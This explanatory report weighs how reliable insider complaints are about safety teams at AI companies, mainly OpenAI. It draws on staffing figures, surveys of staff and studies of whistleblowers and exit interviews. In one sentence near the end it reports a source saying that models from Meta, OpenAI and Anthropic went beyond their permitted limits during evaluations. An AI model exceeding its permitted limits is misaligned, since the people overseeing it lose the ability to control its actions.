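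### How many people work on safety

Zico Kolter, the OpenAI director who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, gave the largest figure. He told the court in Musk's lawsuit that about 200 people at the company work on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a live report on the trial. The groups he listed build guardrails, run evaluations, apply the Preparedness Framework, train models to follow human values, write the rules for how models should behave and carry out investigations. He added that other teams continue some of the research once done by the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. As a director of the company on trial, Kolter had reason to define safety work broadly.

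Kokotajlo's estimate concerns a much smaller group. He estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who worked on the long-term risks of AGI had left by August 2024. He is the only source for that estimate, but Goldman named ten people who had left, which is most of the 14 departures Kokotajlo implied.

Others repeated the figure less precisely. By October, Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. Many readers would take that to include the people who stop ChatGPT from giving bomb-making instructions, whom Kokotajlo had not counted. If OpenAI had a hypothetical 100 safety staff of all kinds that summer, 14 departures would be 14 per cent.

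Still, the long-term safety group seems to have lost people unusually fast. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024 and stayed about a year, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the whole company had a little over 1,000 employees when he arrived and more than 3,000 a year later, when he was in the top 30 per cent by length of service. That would mean about 900 of the original thousand or so were still there, and perhaps a tenth or a fifth had left. These are round numbers from a slightly later period, but the share who left is far below Kokotajlo's figure of half.

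OpenAI's safety leaders have changed often. 苗 (2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, counted Heidecke's exit in July 2026 as the sixth by a senior safety leader in two years, though the total depends on who qualifies as senior. 苗 named Leike, Brundage, Adler and Andrea Vallone, who founded a research team on model policy and then joined Anthropic, but not Lilian Weng, a safety lead who left in November 2024.

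Counts of departures also miss people who change jobs inside the company. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's Preparedness team had lost two leaders in under a year. OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post the next spring to become an intern on a healthcare team. French-Owen would probably read little into such moves. From what he had seen at the company, he guessed that growth explained about 70 per cent of leaders' departures, because nearly everyone in charge was doing a very different job from two or three years earlier.

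Outsiders have less information about Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI than about OpenAI. Even for OpenAI, Kolter's figure of 200 is for the spring of 2026, two years after many of the best-known critics left. The number of people who have worked on safety there at some point since 2023 must be larger.

### What a few complaints can show about a whole team

Suppose a company has 30 safety staff. Five say that management excluded them from decisions, and the other 25 say nothing. The true share of excluded staff could be anywhere from 17 per cent (5 out of 30), if management consulted all 25, to 100 per cent, if it consulted none of them. If 10 of the 25 then say that management did consult them, the upper bound falls to 67 per cent (20 out of 30) and the lower bound stays at 17 per cent.

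If *r* out of *N* staff report exclusion and *c* report that management consulted them, the true share who were excluded lies between *r*/*N* and (*N* − *c*)/*N*. The difference between these bounds is the share of staff who have said nothing. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Safety staff | Report exclusion | Report consultation | Silent | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
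| 30 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 17% to 100% |
| 30 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 17% to 67% |
| 200 | 5 | 0 | 195 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 200 | 25 | 75 | 100 | 12.5% to 62.5% |

The bounds hold only if everyone who speaks is right and means the same thing by exclusion. If one of the five in the team of 30 misunderstood what happened, the lower bound drops to 13 per cent. The bounds also depend on whether one missed meeting in three years counts as exclusion.

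A random sample would be much more informative than volunteers. If a researcher picked 50 of the 200 staff at random, and all 50 answered and 10 reported exclusion, the share among all 200 would probably be within ten points of 20 per cent. The other 150 would be silent only because nobody had asked them, so their silence would be unrelated to what had happened to them.

Even an unusually well-sourced news story leaves most employees unheard. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Multiple employees complained that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. The sources were spread across both companies and included outsiders. Even if 25 of them had all been OpenAI safety staff, they would have made up only an eighth of that staff,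 going by Kolter's figure of 200.

The Superalignment team's shortage of compute is much better documented. Kahn had six sources for a team that had about 25 members when it closed, and Leike, who led it, said much the same in public. The compute budget applied to the whole team, so it doesn't matter that most members never spoke.

### Why people keep quiet

OpenAI's exit agreements are the best-documented reason for silence. The company stopped enforcing most of them in May 2024, but employees still have financial reasons to stay quiet. Those who leave or lose their jobs normally give up their unvested shares, and those who keep shares may not want to lower their value by speaking out. The amounts are large. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company.

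A foreign researcher whose visa depends on the employer may have to leave the country if dismissed. Dismissal can also limit a researcher's career, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models and there are few other places to study them up close.

By default, no US federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers from retaliation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, though some states and industries have their own rules. Reporting a concern internally can also feel risky. Before Anthropic published its policy, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint.

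Some people stay silent to keep their influence. For a report to the US State Department published in March 2024, the company Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Gladstone's chief executive told Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, that many of those who shared worries thought they would probably lose their say in key decisions if they went public. If that is typical, the public hears mostly from people who have already lost the argument inside their company or given up on it.

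Researchers may also stay silent out of ignorance rather than fear, since they cannot complain about being left out of a decision they never learned about. Strict need-to-know rules make this more likely, and even people without a grievance may find it hard to tell what they are missing. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed" and that it was never clear what the company had promised or whether anyone had followed through. Public accounts are therefore more likely to undercount "not told" than any of the other three forms of exclusion.

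### Why complaints travel further than praise

A safety researcher who persuades management to delay a launch has little reason to speak publicly about it, and confidentiality would probably forbid it anyway. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, introduces a collection of cases from AI and large technology companies, 6 with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. AIWI found that in most of the cases, people had raised the concern internally first and usually went outside only after that failed. This makes the whistleblowers look more reasonable, but it also means that a collection of this kind will contain few of the concerns that a company dealt with properly.

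Journalists also filter researchers' accounts. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) presented same-week resignations from OpenAI and Anthropic as one story about safety researchers walking away, although Hitzig had left over advertising and Sharma's reasons were much harder to identify. KOA's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) covered both Robinson's essay and OpenAI's decision to delay a model over safety concerns, but its headline was only about the essay. Reporters who want a source on safety are also likely to call people who have complained before.

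A job at a competitor can give a critic both a platform and a motive, as with the researchers who left OpenAI for Anthropic, but prior beliefs about AI probably matter more. Two employees could honestly describe the same shortened test in different ways. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone will see an emergency, while a colleague who expects ordinary software problems may put it down to a busy week.

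Safety staff are likely to be more alarmed about AI than the engineers around them, even at a company that listens to them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The paper treats this as a gap in knowledge, and studying the subject may well make people more worried. But worried people are also more likely to study it, and the survey cannot easily separate the two explanations, though either would lead to this difference between safety staff and engineers.

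Public debate exaggerates the difference between researchers who speak and those who stay silent. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues thought a few powerful voices dominated the discussion and drew attention to extreme promises and threats, so they surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026).

Confidentiality and fear of retaliation most discourage people who want to describe a particular launch, with dates and names. The press is most interested in broad warnings about the future, which reveal no secrets. This would explain why resignation statements are much more often about the race to AGI than about being left out of a particular meeting. The public record probably overstates how many safety staff are leaving in despair and understates how many could describe a specific failure.

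### What surveys of staff have found

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports the results of a 2026 Movchan Agency survey of AI workers. In the survey, 82 per cent said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear that the industry would blacklist them, and 40 per cent feared losing equity.

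This is some evidence that the pressures are real, but it is weak evidence about safety staff at frontier companies. "AI workers" is a far wider category, and the question covered concerns about a system's capability or accuracy as well as its safety. The 82 per cent would include an engineer who did not object to an exaggerated sales demonstration. The figure also counts people who did not speak up, so it does not measure how often companies overrule advice.

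Researchers at the University of Manchester reached a similar conclusion about AI engineers. They found that the engineers knew about ethical risks but worked in cultures that kept them from acting. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said that their policies protect people who report in good faith without being certain of a violation. Employees may not know about these protections. Some insiders have said in interviews that they are not well informed about their company's procedures and feel uncomfortable asking.

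AIWI has designed a survey that comes closer to what is needed. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and its questions cover what concerns they could raise, what stops them, how their company evaluates concerns and which channels exist. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved the questions. The survey is anonymous, and respondents do not have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes industry questions that only insiders should be able to answer.

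The design should make people more willing to answer, but taking part is still voluntary, so those with a grievance may be more likely to respond. AIWI also does not intend to compare or rank companies. That is sensible if it wants employees to trust it, but the results will not show whether OpenAI excludes safety staff more often than Meta does.

### Accounts that point the other way

French-Owen wrote the fullest favourable account by a former employee. Willison (2025) found details in it about OpenAI's internal culture that he had not seen elsewhere, which suggests that such accounts are rare. French-Owen said that he did not leave because of any personal drama and that everyone he met was trying to do the right thing. Safety, he wrote, was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's critics online. He saw many people working on it, mostly on practical risks such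 as abuse, self-harm, political bias and biological weapons. Some worked on theoretical dangers, such as an AI that seeks power, but these were not the focus. He thought OpenAI should publish far more of this work.

His account is compatible with Kokotajlo's, because a company can employ more people to make its current products safe while the group that worries about superintelligence shrinks. If both men are right, OpenAI was spending more on safety overall but less on the risks of superintelligence, which the best-known critics cared about.

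French-Owen also gives some reasons why staff might not be told things even when nobody means to exclude them. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally. A safety researcher who learns of a launch from a newspaper may therefore be getting the same treatment as everyone else, though someone whose job is to test the product has a stronger claim to know. French-Owen also describes small groups starting projects without asking permission, and several teams building versions of the same thing before anyone noticed. It would be difficult to keep a complete list of what needs a safety review under those conditions.

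However, he was not on the safety staff. He helped build Codex, a coding agent that went from its first lines of code to launch in seven weeks, and he is proud of that speed. He doesn't describe how anyone tested Codex for safety, and a member of the testing team might have remembered those weeks differently. He also wrote that the quality of the work might draw him back to OpenAI, which gave him some reason to write kindly about the company.

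Some people working on safety have said they were heard, including the preparedness team's representative who defended the one-week test of GPT-4o, though he was speaking for the company. Korbak and his colleagues are more persuasive, because OpenAI had just dismissed them when they said they had been able to disagree openly there. Companies can also point to decisions that favoured safety. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. That is good news, but it doesn't show who asked for the delay.

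### Why so many of the accounts concern OpenAI

Most of the named critics worked at OpenAI, a few at Anthropic or Google, and almost none at Meta or any Chinese company. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI behaved worse, and the Superalignment team's compute shortage and the exit agreements give this some support. But xAI has produced far fewer complaints, so conduct alone cannot explain the pattern if Campbell was right that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

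The number of complaints also depends on how many safety researchers a company employs. OpenAI has had many, and it recruited some of them with an unusually ambitious promise about superintelligence, so they could be disappointed by a specific commitment. A company that had hired nobody to worry about losing control of AI would receive no complaints from such people and would look better in a simple count. This may partly explain why Meta has drawn fewer complaints. Its chief scientist in 2024, Yann LeCun, thought the danger to humanity was overhyped, and researchers who disagreed with him had reason to apply elsewhere.

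Press attention certainly affects how much evidence there is about each company. French-Owen called OpenAI the most visible of the big AI companies and was shocked by the scrutiny it received. Musk's lawsuit then exposed private messages and sworn testimony of a kind that outsiders rarely see from any company. If a similar case had opened Meta's or Google DeepMind's files, the balance of evidence might be quite different.

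Secrecy at other companies is the hardest explanation to test, because strict secrecy and good conduct both produce silence. Some Meta employees may have complained already. Gladstone interviewed people from Meta, but its report withheld interviewees' names and employers, so readers can't tell whether any of the worries it quotes came from there. Public incidents have not been enough to bring people forward. According to 苗, Meta's models, like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, have gone beyond their permitted limits during evaluations. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) mentioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when it described employees joining public campaigns on AI policy.

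Outsiders have even less evidence about Chinese companies. 苗 writes for a Chinese audience, but the article describes upheavals only in American and British safety teams. Chinese developers may have fewer people studying catastrophic risk, or such people may face greater dangers if they speak, or foreign reporters may not know them. AIWI's survey covers only Western companies, so it doesn't help choose between these explanations.

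OpenAI has drawn the most complaints, and its staff numbers and press attention probably explain much of its lead. But these factors don't cast doubt on the compute shortage or the exit agreements, which would be just as well documented even if every other company had treated its staff worse.

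## What studies of whistleblowers and departing employees show

Many accounts of exclusion rest largely on one person's word. Nobody has measured how often AI safety researchers are right when they complain about their employers, but scholars of accounting, finance and management have compared other employees' complaints with investigations, lawsuits and later surveys. These scholars had no definitive record of what happened to check the complaints against, so each study's definition of a correct complaint matters as much as its numbers.

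### How often employers confirm a complaint

The largest collection of complaints comes from internal hotlines, which let employees report misconduct to their company by telephone or online. NAVEX, which sells these hotlines and software for managing the cases, publishes figures every year. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports made to 4,052 organisations in 2025. The median organisation found 44 per cent of the allegations it investigated to be at least partly correct.

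The way this rate is calculated favours the employees, because it counts partly true complaints as confirmed and excludes those with too little information to decide. If a company receives 100 allegations, cannot resolve 20 and confirms 35, its rate is 35 out of 80, or 44 per cent, although it confirmed only 35 per cent of what it received. On the other hand, the employer is investigating itself and may prefer to find nothing wrong. NAVEX also has a commercial interest in showing that hotlines produce useful reports.

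Rates ranged from 8 per cent to 83 per cent, even after excluding the highest and lowest tenth of organisations. Some organisations receive few reports, so their rates fluctuate, but investigators probably also differ in how much proof they require.

Confirmation rates also varied widely with the subject of the complaint. Employers confirmed 74 per cent of reports about misuse of company property and 64 per cent of those about health and safety, but only 32 per cent of those about discrimination and 16 per cent of those about retaliation. An investigator can inspect a blocked fire exit, but to confirm retaliation, they have to show that a manager punished someone because of a complaint, and the manager will usually offer another reason. Employers also have more to lose by admitting retaliation, so the low rate doesn't mean that five in six of these employees were wrong.

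### What happened to the companies afterwards

Lawsuits and fines offer a check that does not depend on the employer's verdict. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million NAVEX reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer major lawsuits. The two researchers had published figures from an earlier draft in a CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). In that draft, a rise of one standard deviation in hotline use, which is a typical difference between companies, was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 per cent less paid in settlements.

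Stubben and Welch think complaints help managers deal with problems before they become expensive, which could only happen if a fair number of the complaints were true. But good management may lead a company both to encourage complaints and to avoid lawsuits. In the earlier draft, they found that companies with weaker governance used their hotlines less, which fits this explanation. They also could not judge whether any complaint was right, because they had no access to the text of the reports.

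Bowen, Call and Rajgopal (2010), in *Whistle blowing target firm characteristics and economic consequences*, studied companies whose employees had publicly accused them of financial misconduct. Over the five days around the news, share prices fell by an average of 2.8 per cent relative to the market, and by 7.3 per cent when the allegation was about manipulating reported earnings. The accused companies were also more likely than similar companies to have to correct their accounts later and to face shareholder lawsuits.

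Investors therefore took the allegations seriously, and later events often justified this. But we cannot infer from an average how many of the accusers were right, since a few enormous frauds could account for much of it. A share price can also fall because investors expect an expensive lawsuit, whether or not the company did anything wrong.

*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) used whistleblower cases obtained from the US government and found that misreporting fell at accused companies relative to others for at least two years after the year of the allegation. This suggests that many of the accused companies had reporting problems to correct, although an innocent company might also become more cautious after an accusation.

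The best-known study in this field starts instead with frauds and traces who exposed them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) collected 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7 per cent), although detecting fraud is closer to the auditors' and the regulator's jobs. The three economists explain this partly by the access employees have to relevant information in their normal work.

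This study covers only alleged frauds serious enough to have led to a substantial settlement or a bankruptcy, so false accusations by employees elsewhere would not change the 17 per cent figure. It therefore cannot show that whistleblowers are reliable, though people sometimes cite it as proof that they are. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* has a similar limit, since it leaves out allegations that led to no enforcement action. To learn how often insiders are right, a researcher has to start with the complaints and follow all of them, including the ones that came to nothing.

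### What people say when they leave

Many companies interview departing employees about their reasons for leaving. *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints*, by König, Richter and Isak, reviews several decades of research on whether the answers are honest. In 1969 Lefkowitz and Katz compared the reasons employees gave in exit interviews with those they gave in a later questionnaire, and the two matched only weakly. In the interviews, employees had withheld opinions and given reasons that sounded more acceptable. Researchers in several countries have since found similar distortions.

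Departing employees may be less candid in exit interviews because they want a good reference or the chance to come back, and because the interviewer is often their boss. Personnel staff seem not to share the researchers' doubts. Johns surveyed 57 of them in Australia for *Human Resource Practitioners’ Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, and about 90 per cent thought departing employees answered honestly. The sample was small and recruited through personal contacts, so the exact figure means little.

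A polite farewell is therefore weak evidence that someone left happy. If they give a harsher account a year later, the change alone doesn't show which account is accurate.

König and colleagues also surveyed 164 Germans who had resigned from a job. The 67 who had been given an exit interview felt more attached to their former employer and complained about it less, apparently because they felt the company had treated them fairly as they left. The survey can't prove that the interview made the difference, because how employees resigned affected their chances of getting one. But it suggests that how much people complain depends on their last few weeks as well as the years before.

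Even a completely honest leaver can give a misleading picture of why people leave. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compared exit interviews with a study that followed nurses at the same hospital and compared those who resigned with those who stayed. Exit interviews have no such comparison group. If, say, 80 per cent of both departing and remaining nurses complain about night shifts, the shifts may be as bad as the leavers say, but the complaint doesn't explain why some nurses left and others stayed.

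### How honest insiders go wrong

An employee who describes an event accurately can still be wrong about its cause. Someone demoted a month after making a complaint knows the dates, but did not hear managers discuss the demotion. The hotline figures don't show how often this happens, because an allegation that gets the event right and the explanation wrong may count as partly correct, and therefore as confirmed.

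Hindsight is another problem. After something has gone badly, a minor doubt can look like a clear warning, and it is easy to forget the doubts that came to nothing. When Dyck and colleagues removed weak cases from their sample, they dropped 14 in which executives had made an optimistic statement and the results were poor, but the company could not have known this when it made the statement. These were lawsuits by investors, so they don't provide an error rate for employees. The rule is still useful, because it means judging people by what they could have known at the time.

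A grievance can affect what people report and whether they report it. Stubben and Welch argue in *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) that people are more likely to make a trivial complaint about something done to them than about something done to a colleague. That seems right, but people whom a company has wronged are also the most likely to have a grievance, so a grievance alone is a poor reason to dismiss a claim.

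In the NAVEX data, management was 47.7 per cent more likely to confirm second-hand reports, in which employees repeat what a colleague told them, than first-hand ones. Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) says second-hand reports were nearly twice as likely to be confirmed. Both figures come from reports made between 2004 and 2017, so they probably differ because the method changed.

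According to the finance magazine CFO, the "second-hand" reports in this result include those from people who overheard something or came across a document by accident. Many readers would consider a document better evidence than a witness. Management also judges whether a report is confirmed. For *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on why managers favoured second-hand reports. The managers suspected first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest, and assumed that people pass on a colleague's problem only when it is legitimate. Some of the 47.7 per cent may therefore reflect managers' beliefs about the people who complain rather than the quality of the complaints.

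Still, Stubben and Welch found that companies with more second-hand reports had fewer lawsuits and fines, so these reports probably contain useful information. Hotline data record how the reporter learned of the problem, so an investigator can go back to the original witness. The danger is greater when someone repeats a colleague's story as personal experience, because the listener doesn't know there is another person to ask.

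### What makes an account more reliable

Direct knowledge still helps establish what happened, but the findings on second-hand reports suggest that a detached colleague who has seen the paperwork can be a better source than a participant with something at stake.

Employees' willingness to risk harm to themselves by speaking out is some evidence of sincerity. In Dyck and colleagues' sample, 82 per cent of the named employees said that they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed because they had exposed the fraud. Few people would risk that for a story they did not believe. They could still be mistaken, and the 82 per cent figure rests on the employees' own untested allegations.

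The hotline figures show a similar pattern. Employers confirmed 50 per cent of reports from people who gave their names and 34 per cent of anonymous ones. People who give their names take a greater risk, so they may be more careful about what they report. Part of the difference may also come from the investigation, because named reporters are easier to question. Only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters returned to the system after filing.

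A reward does not necessarily make an account unreliable either. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, and successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where such rewards are common, and 14 per cent elsewhere. In a later summary, Dyck and colleagues wrote that rewards in healthcare did not appear to have led to an excessive number of frivolous suits. Motive seems to influence who comes forward more than whether they are right, though one industry is limited evidence.

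None of these studies directly measures how much a dated document or an additional witness adds, but Dyck and colleagues found that news reports sometimes contradicted popular memory. They read roughly 800 reports per case to establish who first brought each scandal to light. The press calls Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but they concluded that the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal had set events in motion before she contributed. Their results held when they repeated the analysis using only the cases with the clearest evidence.

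They also admitted that a discovery they had credited to someone else could have come from an employee's secret tip. Anyone counting sources has the same problem, because an employee who speaks in public may also have been a newspaper's anonymous source.

### From fraud to safety decisions

Fraud has a legal definition, so a court can in principle decide whether an accuser was right, but courts seldom do. The cases that Dyck and colleagues studied ended before any verdict, and the researchers could not tell deliberate fraud from gross negligence or honest mistakes. It is even harder to decide whether a company consulted its safety team enough, because there is often no standard for this. An investigator can check whether a required review took place, but if the rule requires only that leaders consider advice, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the company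 left the team out.

The percentages therefore can't be applied to resignation statements, for example by giving one a 44 per cent chance of being true. More than half of the reports that Stubben and Welch analysed were about personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and none of NAVEX's 24 types of complaint covers being left out of a decision.

Hotline reports and resignation posts also have different audiences. A hotline report is confidential, and the person filing it usually wants a manager to act. People write resignation posts for the public, former colleagues and perhaps their next employer, which may lead them to exaggerate or to be more careful. The exit-interview research finds that people soften their criticism when they talk privately with an employer, but there is no good reason to assume they do the same in public.

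The difference between types of complaint is more likely to carry over to AI companies than any single rate is, because investigators in any industry find it easier to confirm that something happened than why someone did it.

### Tests for an insider's account

- Separate what the speaker personally saw, heard or read from what the speaker concludes about other people's motives, which needs more support.
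- If the speaker learned of something from a colleague, find out who the original witness was and whether the speaker checked the story or saw a document.
- Look for records made at the time, and compare the speaker's earlier statements with later ones.
- Judge a decision by what people could have known when they made it, whatever happened afterwards.
- Consider what the speaker stood to gain or lose, and how the speaker left, but don't reject a claim on those grounds alone.
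- Trace accounts that seem separate back to their sources, and count those with the same origin once.
- Find out who decided whether the complaint was justified, what written standard they used and whether they had an interest in the answer.
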